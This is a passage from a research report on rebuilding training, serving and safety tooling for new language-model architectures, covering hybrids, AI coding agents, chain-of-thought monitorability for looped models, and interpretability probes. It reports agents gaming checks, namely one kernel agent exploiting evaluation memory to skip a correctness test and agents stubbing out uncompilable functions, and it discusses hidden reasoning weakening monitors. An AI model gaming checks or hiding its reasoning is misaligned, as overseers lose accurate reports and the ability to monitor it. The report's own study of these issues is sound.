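After further training on long texts, the converted model scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, against 72.0 for full attention. On the part of RULER that requires following a chain of variables, it scored 96.8 against 97.8. Conversion probably worked here but not with sliding windows because a head that retrieves distant information can still reach any token the index selects. Lai and colleagues say there is still a gap in long-context retrieval.

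MiniMax has published two sets of speed claims for contexts of a million tokens. Before the launch, VentureBeat reported that M3's design would process prompts 9.7 times as fast as M2's and generate text 15.6 times as fast. The launch text, copied in Hugging Face's *MiniMax M3 zhenwu FlagOS*, rounds these down to 9 and 15 and puts compute per token at a twentieth of the previous generation's. Lai and colleagues measured speedups of 14.2 times for prompts and 7.6 times for generation on H800 GPUs, but they compared sparse and full attention with the same number of heads, so the two sets needn't agree. All of these figures come from MiniMax. Modular's *Day Zero* (2026) announced that its cloud service could run M3 on 12 June, the day the weights came out. This shows that serving software was ready, but it doesn't verify the model's speed or quality.

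### Alibaba's hybrids

Alibaba released Qwen3-Next in September 2025, a month before M2. It uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers and full attention in the fourth. vLLM supported it at release. Alibaba used the same arrangement in Qwen3.5 in early 2026. The largest version of Qwen3.5 has 397 billion parameters.

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) compares full attention with two hybrid designs. The Qwen team trained three 25-billion-parameter models on 480 billion tokens each. Both hybrids kept full attention in every fourth layer, and the sliding windows covered only 128 tokens.

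| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid | Gated DeltaNet hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.7 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| MATH | 49.4 | 45.5 | 54.0 |
| EvalPlus (code) | 51.0 | 52.1 | 49.7 |
| MultiPL-E (code) | 39.7 | 41.9 | 47.5 |
| Average of nine tests | 49.9 | 51.2 | 53.8 |

Gated DeltaNet's apparent clear win comes from nine tests, none of which measures long-context performance. On average, even the sliding-window hybrid, the kind of design that failed at MiniMax, beats full attention on these tests. MiniMax's first hybrid also did well on short-context tests. Better evidence for Alibaba's choice is that it kept the design for a much larger model and then for another generation.

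Some faults appeared only late in development. When the Qwen team removed position information from the full-attention layers, pretraining looked almost the same, but after post-training the model was much more likely to keep writing without stopping. Moonshot also leaves position information out of Kimi K3's full-attention layers, but relies on the linear layers to supply it. A choice that causes trouble in one hybrid may therefore work in a very similar one.

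The remaining attention layers also needed changes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the first token of a text receives 46.7% of the attention in a standard layer, and that a gate of the kind Qwen3.5 uses reduces this to 4.8%. The reduction matters more when few layers can access exact details from earlier in the text.

Alibaba also started with slow code. Its newer kernels, which came almost a year after Qwen3-Next, run Gated DeltaNet's forward pass two to three times as fast as the public Triton version and the backward pass about twice as fast. Alibaba had shipped two generations of hybrids in the meantime.

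The latest model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, beats the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on eight of 14 tests and trails by at most 2.6 points on the rest, though it took about a ninth of the compute to train. The comparison doesn't measure the benefit of linear attention, because both models use it. The new model was also trained with a different optimizer, and it has wider connections between layers and a large lookup table for short phrases. These changes raised the best learning rate and batch size, so the team had to fit new rules for choosing them.

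### From Kimi Linear to Kimi K3

Moonshot published Kimi Linear in October 2025, days after M2. The model has 48 billion parameters and the same three-to-one mixture as Alibaba's hybrids. Its linear layer, Kimi Delta Attention, resembles Gated DeltaNet but lets each channel of the state decay at its own rate. In the company's matched comparisons, Kimi Linear equals or beats full attention on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning, and it generates text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context.

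Moonshot released the kernels with vLLM support and said users wouldn't have to change their caching or scheduling software. That is true of basic use, but SemiAnalysis describes extra rules for prefix caching with Kimi K3. vLLM saves the recurrent state every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt, so memory use still grows with the conversation, though slowly.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them used per token, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* benchmark page. K3 is nearly 60 times the size of Kimi Linear, which SemiAnalysis considers the proof of concept. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* places K3 just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks. Besides its linear attention, K3 is unusual in letting layers draw directly on the outputs of earlier parts of the network, as SemiAnalysis explains.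 vLLM supported K3 as soon as Moonshot released the weights on 27 July.

K3, a model with mostly linear layers, comes close to the best closed models. Nobody has published a comparison at that size with a full-attention model trained with the same data and compute, so it is unknown whether full attention would have done worse. The same is unknown for NVIDIA's Nemotron hybrids.

### How much a hybrid could save

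M2's published dimensions give a rough idea of what MiniMax gave up. Its weights take about 2 × 9.8 billion operations per token. With heads of length 128, attention adds an average, for a text of $N$ tokens, of

$$2 \times 48 \times 128 \times 62 \times N \approx 760{,}000\,N$$

The last column assumes a hybrid that keeps a quarter of the attention layers and, generously, that the linear layers are free.

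| Length of text | Attention's share of all arithmetic | Largest saving from a hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 24% | 1.2× |
| 32,768 tokens | 56% | 1.7× |
| 196,608 tokens | 88% | 3.0× |
| 1,048,576 tokens | 98% | 3.7× |

MiniMax trained M2 on 19.9 of its 29.2 trillion tokens before extending the context beyond 8,192 tokens, so for most of pretraining a hybrid could have reduced compute by at most a factor of about 1.2. If the hybrid had run at 30% hardware utilization and the transformer at 40%, the hybrid would have been slower. A hybrid would have saved more compute at inference, but M2 handled at most 196,608 tokens, and most requests would have been shorter.

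M3 accepts up to a million tokens, so a form of attention that needs less compute would save much more in it. At that length, even in a hybrid, the quarter of layers that still use full attention account for about 91% of the arithmetic. This probably explains why companies with hybrids have started to replace those layers too. Alibaba switched them to sparse attention late in the pretraining of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Moonshot did the same in K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November 2026, and left all 69 linear layers in place.

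### Which inputs caused the delay

| From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of Gated DeltaNet, December 2024 | Qwen3-Next, September 2025 | 9 |
| Kimi Linear, October 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 9 |
| MiniMax's return to full attention, October 2025 | M3, June 2026 | 8 |

These intervals are longer than the delay caused by missing inputs, because building a model of 2.8 trillion parameters takes months whatever kind of attention it uses, and MiniMax also worked on M2.5 and M2.7 between M2 and M3. Nobody outside the companies knows how much sooner the new designs would have arrived with perfect tests and software.

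Immature serving software can't have been decisive on its own, since Alibaba and Moonshot faced the same gaps in public engines and still released hybrids within weeks of M2. But their first hybrids were small, while MiniMax had already trained a large one and seen it fall short. MiniMax's hybrid also had half their share of full-attention layers, and it used an older kind of linear attention that doesn't erase an outdated value before writing a new one. Its trouble with multi-hop reasoning may therefore have come from that particular hybrid. A better test could have shown this earlier, so evaluation is the most likely cause of delay at MiniMax, with serving software second.

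The cases come from three Chinese companies that publish their models' weights. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose what kind of attention their best models use, so one of them could have adopted hybrid attention much earlier, or tried it and given up.

The expected savings were also small enough that companies lost little by waiting. Suppose 80% of the text in a service's prompts is already in its prefix cache. An engine that can't reuse that text has to process five times as many prompt tokens. A design that cuts the cost per token by a factor of 3 would then make prompts more expensive overall, while one that cuts it by a factor of 10 would still halve the total. With a tenfold saving, a company would have good reason to launch without prefix caching and add it later.

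A weakness in reasoning is harder to accept, because faster answers don't help if they are wrong. But if the saving also applied to training, the large experiments that reveal this would cost a tenth as much, so the company could find the weakness sooner.

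## Engineers' know-how and AI coding agents

A team can copy another team's tests and serving software, but experience is harder to copy. Engineers who have trained many models can often tell a harmless jump in the loss from a serious one, or guess which results from small experiments won't hold at full size, without having written down how they do it. Nobody has that experience with a new architecture at first. How long this delays the architecture depends on how much of the old experience still applies and how much of the work AI coding agents can do.

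### What happens during a long run

In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a transformer with 175 billion parameters, along with its engineers' logbook. The logbook has 114 pages and covers the work of nine people, according to *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, a post on the fast.ai forum.

In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts of the training run in two months, and that the team swapped out more than 100 machines. They estimate that the software also restarted the run automatically at least 70 times. Lockwood estimates that the job was running 52% to 59% of the time.

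The loss also diverged several times. Lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier saved copy worked, but the engineers had to learn which copy to use. OPT's gradients were 16-bit numbers, in a format that can't hold values below about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a gradient of 10⁻⁸ would have become zero. To avoid this, the code multiplied the loss by a large factor and reduced the factor whenever a result became too big to store. Zhang and colleagues noticed that divergences tended to coincide with this factor collapsing to zero and the values in the final layer growing sharply. They therefore restarted from copies where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the values shrank. They also tried a simpler optimizer, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

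Hardware failures have since become easier to handle. Meta's largest Llama 3 model trained on about 16,000 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every three hours, and software dealt with nearly all of them. The rates per GPU per day are roughly

$$\text{OPT: } \frac{105}{992 \times 60} \approx 0.0018 \qquad \text{Llama 3: } \frac{419}{16{,}000 \times 54} \approx 0.0005$$

Software faults can be harder to find. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes training SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter transformer, on 384 H100s for nearly a month. Training slowed sharply within hours of the launch. The engineers found that the shared storage was evicting parts of the 24 TB dataset and then fetching them back, so they copied the data onto every machine, but the slowdowns continued. They ruled out hardware after seeing the same slowdowns on any single machine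 they tried. The only other change since the earlier tests was the planned number of training steps, and the engineers found that the program that fed text to the model was building an index that grew with every step.

A replacement program restored the speed but made the loss noisier. This reminded the team of a bug from years before. The program read each document from start to finish, so one long file of bad code could fill a whole batch. Shuffling the text beforehand solved that.

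The last fault was the hardest to see. After a trillion tokens, the loss was still falling normally, but the model scored worse than its smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter predecessor had at the same point in training. The software split large matrices between two GPUs and gave both GPUs the same random seed, so their starting weights were correlated. The team had to start again, which wasted about two days of training, or around $40,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

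Hugging Face found this bug within a day of noticing the low scores, because it had already tested almost everything else and had saved versions of the predecessor. A team with a new architecture would have no predecessor to compare with. If its model scored badly, the cause might be a bug or the design, and the team could abandon a good design because of one wrong seed.

### Which lessons carry over

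Even with transformers, experienced people don't always agree on whether a training run is failing. Marin, an open research project, began training a 32-billion-parameter model with a design like Llama 3's. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports persistent loss spikes from around step 70,000. The run had already had far more spikes than Marin's 8-billion-parameter model or its trials at 70 billion. Marin asked outsiders for advice. Some said the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes looked acceptable.

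Marin tried limiting the gradients more strictly, skipping outlying batches, and limiting the size of updates, but none of these made much difference. The finished Marin model has a different design, which normalizes the queries and keys inside attention.

This table sorts some of the lessons from these runs by how widely they should apply.

| Lesson | Run | Where it should apply |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the data on each machine, with a loaded spare ready | SmolLM3 | Any large run |
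| Try to reproduce a slowdown on one machine before blaming hardware | SmolLM3 | Any large run |
| Give each part of a split matrix its own random seed | SmolLM3 | Any network split across GPUs |
| Compare scores with an earlier model at the same stage | SmolLM3 | Only designs that have an earlier model |
| Lower the learning rate and restart from an earlier copy | OPT-175B | Probably most networks, by different amounts |
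| Restart where the loss factor is still healthy | OPT-175B | Any design, but only with that number format |
| Normalize queries and keys | Marin 32B | Attention, with a close equivalent in Mamba |

Most of these lessons don't depend on attention, and some aren't specific to language models. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) teaches large-scale training to people who know supercomputers but may never have trained a language model. Much of its lecture is about failed machines, shared file systems and saving copies.

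The last row also carries over more than it seems to. Falcon Mamba's engineers stabilized their model by normalizing the quantities that control what each token writes to the state and what the layer reads out. These play the same roles as keys and queries, so the two fixes are closely related. An engineer who knew one might well have guessed the other, at least when the change is to the sequence layer. But a model that changes its weights while processing input could fail in ways that have no counterpart in a transformer.

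Know-how can also become part of a design. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes three transformers, the largest with 400 billion parameters, that completed training without a loss spike. Their design includes extra normalization and gates on attention. Someone who copies it may get much of the stability without knowing which past failures led to each part. A new architecture starts without these additions, and its developers have to find out which ones it needs.

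Knowing which small experiments to trust may be the hardest skill to transfer. A talk about OPT-175B at @Scale, an engineering conference, covered the limits of small-scale results. Earlier research had recommended a data mixture with 25% code because code seemed to improve other skills too, but Hugging Face found in its own tests that this much code clearly hurt English scores, so it used 10%. It almost never runs post-training trials on a different base model, because the results depend too much on the model. The Olmo team had to run each post-training stage several times. Engineers with a new architecture would know how to set up such tests but would have few past results to help them interpret the outcomes.

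### If an outsider found the new design

An outsider who invented a new architecture would know which versions had failed and why, and the large companies would know how to run thousands of chips, but neither would know how the design behaves in a long training run. Hugging Face thinks two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Llama 3. But they would be copying a design whose problems other people had already solved, and Hugging Face warns that starting fresh means "rediscovering every problem yourself".

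It also argues that teams learn mainly by training models, so one that trains a model every quarter improves much faster than one that trains a model every year. If it took four full runs to learn how a new design behaves, the faster team would need one year and the slower team four. If the inventor published the design, a large company would probably overtake the inventor in practical knowledge, because it could pay for more runs. The inventor could stay ahead by keeping the design secret or by joining a company that had the chips.

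Published reports would help latecomers only partly, since they mostly describe what worked. Hugging Face wrote its guide partly to correct this.

Outsiders would have an advantage in building the brain-like system that Byrnes expects. If it needed only about ten H100s, experience with thousands of chips would help little, and an inventor could afford enough full-size runs to learn from them.

### Kernels written by agents

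Writing a kernel suits an AI agent because a program can check the result. The agent gets a slow version of an operation, writes a faster one, and tests whether both give the same numbers. KernelBench, which Stanford researchers published in 2025, contains 250 tasks of this kind. At first even the best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of them.

Systems that try many versions have done better. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become starting points for the next round. Google reported that AlphaEvolve made a matrix-multiplication kernel for Gemini 23% faster and cut the model's training time by 1%. If $s$ is the share of training time that the kernel took up, then

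$$s\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right) = 0.01, \qquad s \approx 5\%$$

so most of the time went on other things. In 2026 *AVO* reported a harder test. Over seven days, its agents produced attention kernels for the B200 that were up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, which experts had already tuned for that chip.

Reports of much larger gains deserve suspicion. In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI claimed that its AI CUDA Engineer had made common operations 10 to 100 times as fast. Outside users soon found that one of its most impressive kernels was slower than the original, and Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited memory in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check. For example, if a checker leaves the right answer in memory, a kernel that does nothing may return that answer and appear correct and extremely fast.

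The chip's peak speed gives a quick way to catch some of these errors. If the original code runs at 40% of that peak, no kernel that does the same arithmetic can be more than 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as fast.

Agents' code for a new architecture could still be tested, since the inventor will almost certainly have a short, slow program that defines each layer. But making the layers fast may require new mathematics, like the chunked form that made Mamba-2 fast. KernelBench includes Mamba-2, but its design and code were already public. There is little public evidence on whether agents could find such a form for a layer they had never seen. A fair evaluation would give them only the slow program for an unpublished layer and measure how close their code came to the chip's limits.

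The correctness check also has to be strict enough for every use. Small differences between MiniMax-M1's training code and its inference engine stalled reinforcement learning, though many ordinary tests would have missed them.

### Larger engineering jobs

The most striking results on larger jobs come from companies that report on their own models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company repeats for each new Claude model. Claude gets code that trains a small model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3× speedup. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52×. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

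Anthropic warns against reading 52× as a real-world training speedup, because the figure depends on how slow the starting code is. The result is therefore much less impressive for a company whose transformer code is already well tuned. This caveat matters less for a new architecture, since the first version of its code would probably be slow. Byrnes guessed that good engineering gains about 20× over a slapdash start, and agents now seem able to get this kind of gain quickly on a small model.

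In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes a much bigger job, translating 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust. The code was for Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. Sumner used up to 64 Claude agents at a time, and the work took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at public prices. He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a version of Claude that the company hadn't yet released. Willison (2026) provides some outside confirmation that the result works. He searched the installed program of Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used coding tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which shows that it already depends on the new version.

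Bun had an unusually good way to check the translation. Its tests contain over a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the agents could run them unchanged. Sumner also assigned two agents to each piece of code solely to find faults. When he first asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced the functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones, so he had to change the instructions.

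The port introduced 19 known bugs, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for instance, a step inside an assertion always runs, while the similar-looking Rust version drops it from the released program. Agents adapting transformer software to a new architecture could easily make the same kind of mistake. For example, they might keep a familiar line that works only if the engine can cut its stored memory back to any token.

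Megatron-LM, a widely used program for training large models, has about 269,000 lines, half as many as Bun. Hugging Face takes that count from the technical report of TorchTitan, another such program. Size alone therefore wouldn't stop agents from adapting it in a couple of weeks. A lack of tests might, because training software rarely has any as thorough as Bun's. A test that checked only whether the program ran and the loss fell would have missed SmolLM3's seed bug. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without splitting it across GPUs did reveal the bug clearly and took fairly little compute, but someone first had to suspect the split.

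Agents are also starting to do some of this diagnostic work. According to Raschka, MiniMax estimates that its M2.7 model handles 30% to 50% of the daily work of its reinforcement learning experiments. Once researchers have defined an experiment, the model reads the logs, works out why a measurement changed, fixes code and adjusts settings. Raschka notes that this is an internal figure with too little detail for anyone else to reproduce. Anthropic reports that when a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude tried one setting at a time and found the faulty debugging flag in about two hours. Anthropic would have expected the search to take two or three days.

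### Where agents still need people

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. These tasks were well defined, so the share would presumably be higher for open-ended ones.

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested agents using Claude Opus 4.8 on open-ended work, with questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that agents can finish the code and experiments without producing an acceptable answer.

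In a larger test of judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, for example while working out why a training run kept crashing. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Neither set is a fair sample of daily work. Claude seems useful as a second opinion when people are stuck, but less useful as a replacement for a good engineer who is making progress.

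People also have to check what the agents produce. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Human review became a bottleneck. Automatic review helps, but a retrospective analysis found that it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chat service. Reviewing code for a new architecture would be even slower at first, because reviewers couldn't rely on knowing what correct code usually looks like.

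### How quickly a mistake shows

Agents do best where they can quickly check their work against something reliable. The table shows how many attempts fit into 30 days if each must finish before the next starts. The times are illustrative, except for the two days, which is about how long SmolLM3 trained before the bug showed up in its scores.

| Work | What to compare the result with | Time per attempt | Attempts in 30 days |
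|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | The slow version of the same layer | 1 minute | 43,200 |
| Serving software | The same model's output without caching or batching | 1 hour | 720 |
| Training software | An earlier model at the same stage, if there is one | 2 days | 15 |
| Settings for a full-size run | The final result | 30 days | 1 |

An agent that thinks ten times as fast as a person gets far more of the work in the first row done, but hardly any more of the work in the last. Adding agents doesn't help much with the last row, since each full-size run needs most of a company's chips. Agents can run small experiments in parallel, but somebody still has to judge whether the results will hold at full size. Anthropic ran into this problem when its agents carried out a safety research project largely by themselves and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

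Kernels and serving software are therefore likely to become the fastest parts of the rebuild, but the whole project won't shorten in proportion. In the earlier example of a nine-month critical path, cutting three months of kernel work to a week would still leave a little over six months.

Better code would shorten the slow steps indirectly. If agents made training twice as fast, engineers would learn the result of a 30-day run in 15 days. Agents could also watch the run day and night and stop a bad one early. But they would first have to recognize that it was bad, and with a new architecture neither the agents nor the engineers would have seen many good runs to compare it with.

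## Whether safety tools or capability tools are rebuilt first

Most of the inputs discussed so far make a model more capable or cheaper to run. Developers also need tools to check whether a model is safe and to change it if it isn't. If developers have kernels and training recipes for a new architecture long before they have safety tools for it, they will for a time be able to build a powerful model that they can't check as well as the one it replaced.

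How well a safety tool carries over depends on which part of the model it uses.

| Tool | What it uses | What a new design has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests and misuse classifiers | Requests and answers | Text in and text out |
| Refusal training | Example answers, often with their probabilities | A working post-training method |
| Reasoning monitors | The working that a model writes before it answers | Long reasoning that passes through words |
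| Probes, lenses and sparse autoencoders | Internal values between layers | Layers that add to a shared running total |
| Circuit studies | Individual parts, such as attention heads | The same parts |

### Tests, refusals and classifiers

Behavioural tests work like the training environments described earlier, so they should carry over almost unchanged. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model with a reportedly unusual design, describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could compare the two directly because the test didn't depend on how either model worked internally.

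Refusal training needs more care when the generation order changes. A left-to-right model that starts an answer by declining will usually keep declining, but a diffusion model may finalize a later part of the answer first. *A2D* (2025) proposes safety training for models that fill in text in any order. Classifiers that check an answer while the model is writing it also need a small change, since a diffusion model may still revise text that has already been checked. The simplest fix is to wait until each block is final before checking it.

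The same training examples can also produce different results in different models. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three transformers, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, to refuse harmful requests. Both the method and the model's design affected how refusal worked internally and how reliably the researchers could steer it. No method produced refusals that were at once robust, easy to correct with small edits and harmless to general ability. Developers of a new architecture can reuse the examples, but because results vary even among transformers, they shouldn't assume the refusals will be equally robust.

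### Reasoning in words

In an ordinary transformer, information moves up through the layers and can get back to the bottom only as a written token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the text. Because the model learned to write from human writing, people can usually read this text, and a second program can check it for signs of misbehaviour.

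Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes written reasoning as "purely a capabilities play" that happened to help safety. A change made for efficiency can therefore remove that safety benefit. Korbak and colleagues warn that a model capable of long reasoning in its internal activations might not need to put any of its thoughts into words. They suggest that developers consider whether to go ahead with such a design, and explain the decision publicly if they release it.

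Most of the designs in this report keep written reasoning. Hybrids such as M1 and Falcon-H1R reason at length in words, and their recurrent states carry information forward within each layer, not from the last layer back to the first. A diffusion model may revise its reasoning before anyone sees it, but a monitor could save the drafts. A model that learns in use is harder to monitor because it might act on something stored in its weights without mentioning it.

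The main worry is the looped transformer, which doesn't fit neatly into any of the four kinds of change. It keeps attention and still predicts the next token, but it runs some of its layers several times before writing anything. The number of layers that a token passes through is

$$L_{\text{fixed}} + T \times L_{\text{loop}}$$

where $T$ is the number of loops. Ouro-2.6B, a small looped model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and runs all of them four times, which makes 192. More of the reasoning can then happen between one written token and the next.

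In September 2026, The Information reported that Astra uses this technique in part of its network. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring and expects it to get harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. He and his colleagues said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Greenblatt was much more alarmed. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes him as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

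OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra did better on alignment tests. This doesn't show that looping is the cause, because more capable models can also work with less written reasoning. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tried to separate the effects of looping and capability in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*. When they increased the number of loops in Ouro models, monitoring became less reliable on three of eight tasks under adversarial conditions and changed little on the other five. But looped models as a group were not clearly harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

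This is mildly reassuring, but we can learn little about Astra from it. The researchers used Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, the only open models they could find that reasoned well and let them change the number of loops.

If written reasoning disappeared, developers would need a substitute. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) mentions training another model to translate internal reasoning into text. Developers would then have to show that the translation was accurate.

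### Reading a model's internal values

Tools that read internal values carry over better than one might expect. In a transformer, each layer $F_\ell$ adds its output to a running total $h$, called the residual stream:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Mamba and RWKV also keep the residual stream $h$. A new sequence layer changes the computation inside the block function $F$, but a tool can still read $h$.

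Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three such tools on recurrent models. The first, steering, takes the average difference in $h$ between examples that show a behaviour and examples that don't, then adds it to $h$ while the model is answering. This changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model, compared with 0.2 in a transformer trained on the same text. The second, the tuned lens, predicts the next token from the values at each layer. As in transformers, the predictions improved from layer to layer.

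The third tool is the most relevant to safety. The researchers trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads $h$, on prompts that named Alice instead. The probe could still often recover the right answer from the model's internal values when the model gave the wrong one. This worked for Mamba much as it did for the transformer.

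Later work suggests that different architectures arrange some information in similar ways. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) trained a probe to recognize harmful requests inside a Llama transformer, then rotated its coordinates to match those of Falcon Mamba, without stretching or reshaping them. On the hardest category of requests, which they had kept out of training, the transferred probe scored 0.75 and Falcon Mamba's own probe scored 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they fitted the rotation to mismatched prompts, the transferred probe scored only 0.33 in a separate test. They still had to work out again where to read the values, and the best place was each layer's new output, before the model added it to the running total.

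In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) transferred similar tools between 110 pairs of models, using a map they fitted to unlabelled prompts. How much transferred depended on which prompts they used. A developer could therefore move a probe to a new model with little effort, but would need to choose prompts that cover whatever the probe is meant to detect.

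A tool can also seem to work while missing something important. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, adapted a lens that estimates which words a model is close to saying. They looked for intermediate concepts, such as "Seattle" in a question that mentions only the Space Needle. These are the scores for Mamba-2, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Reading the residual stream | Reading the recurrent state |
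|---|---|---|
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 |
| Correcting typos | 0.303 | 0.706 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 |

Someone who used the lens exactly as on a transformer would have got sensible results but missed much of what the model held in memory. Even the new version is incomplete on a Nemotron hybrid, because it leaves out the KV cache.

Diffusion models need different adjustments. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's internal values into features people can often name, such as a topic or a style. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *DLM-Scope* that the usual recipe needed changes for two diffusion models, Dream and LLaDA. They had to choose whether to train the autoencoder on blanked or filled positions, and they had to repeat any steering on every pass. The resulting features were understandable, and steering with them often worked better than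 in comparable left-to-right models.

Circuit studies, which trace how particular parts of a network do a task, carry over least. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) examines how Mamba works out who receives something in a sentence, a task that researchers had already traced in GPT-2. GPT-2's attention heads have no exact counterpart in Mamba, so the tracing has to start again. How to follow cause and effect through a recurrent state is still an open question, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

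### How soon each kind of tool arrived

The table counts months from the publication of Mamba in December 2023 and LLaDA in February 2025.

| Design | Tool | Purpose | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Steering, lenses and probes | Safety | 4 |
| Mamba | Circuit study | Safety | 7 |
| Mamba | Reasoning training on a hybrid | Capability | 16 |
| Mamba | vLLM's V1 engine | Capability | 23 |
| LLaDA | Reasoning training | Capability | 2 |
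| LLaDA | Safety training for any order | Safety | 7 |
| LLaDA | SGLang support | Capability | 10 |
| LLaDA | Sparse autoencoders | Safety | 12 |

Neither kind consistently came first. For Mamba, though, the comparison overstates how quickly safety tools were rebuilt relative to capability tools. Reasoning training took 16 months partly because the method became popular only in 2025, and testing a probe on a small model for a research paper takes much less work than building a reliable serving engine. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) states that companies were already using state-space models in products while principled ways to understand them were still missing.

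### Who has a reason to hurry

A company needs kernels and an inference engine before it can sell a model, but it can sell one whose internal values nobody understands. Far more people work on capability than on safety. A less readable design can also bring large rewards. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, and adds that hidden reasoning is harder for competitors to copy. Olson, in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma*, thinks OpenAI has started a race in which others will also give up readability for such gains.

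Safety researchers also usually need a finished model to study. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang wanted to include Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, in their main tests. But it had no post-training and didn't follow instructions well enough to give meaningful results, so capability work had to come first.

However, companies' own rules can delay a model until someone has tested it. OpenAI says Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before its staff could use it internally. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. A model that reasons silently can still pass a behavioural test, so these rules mostly protect the tools that were easiest to carry over anyway. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capability shouldn't reduce people's ability to scrutinize AI. Preventing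 that would require a stronger rule.

### Automated safety research

AI agents may help safety work keep up with capability work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems, including deception, flattery and following instructions hidden in a document. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, invented training methods and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single GPU.

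The agents' score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that a method closed, combined across several tests by a geometric mean. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% would score

$$(0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.1)^{1/3} = 0.4$$

instead of the ordinary average of 0.57, so agents couldn't do well by fixing one test and ignoring another. The best methods reduced all ten problems and also worked on a test the agents had never seen.

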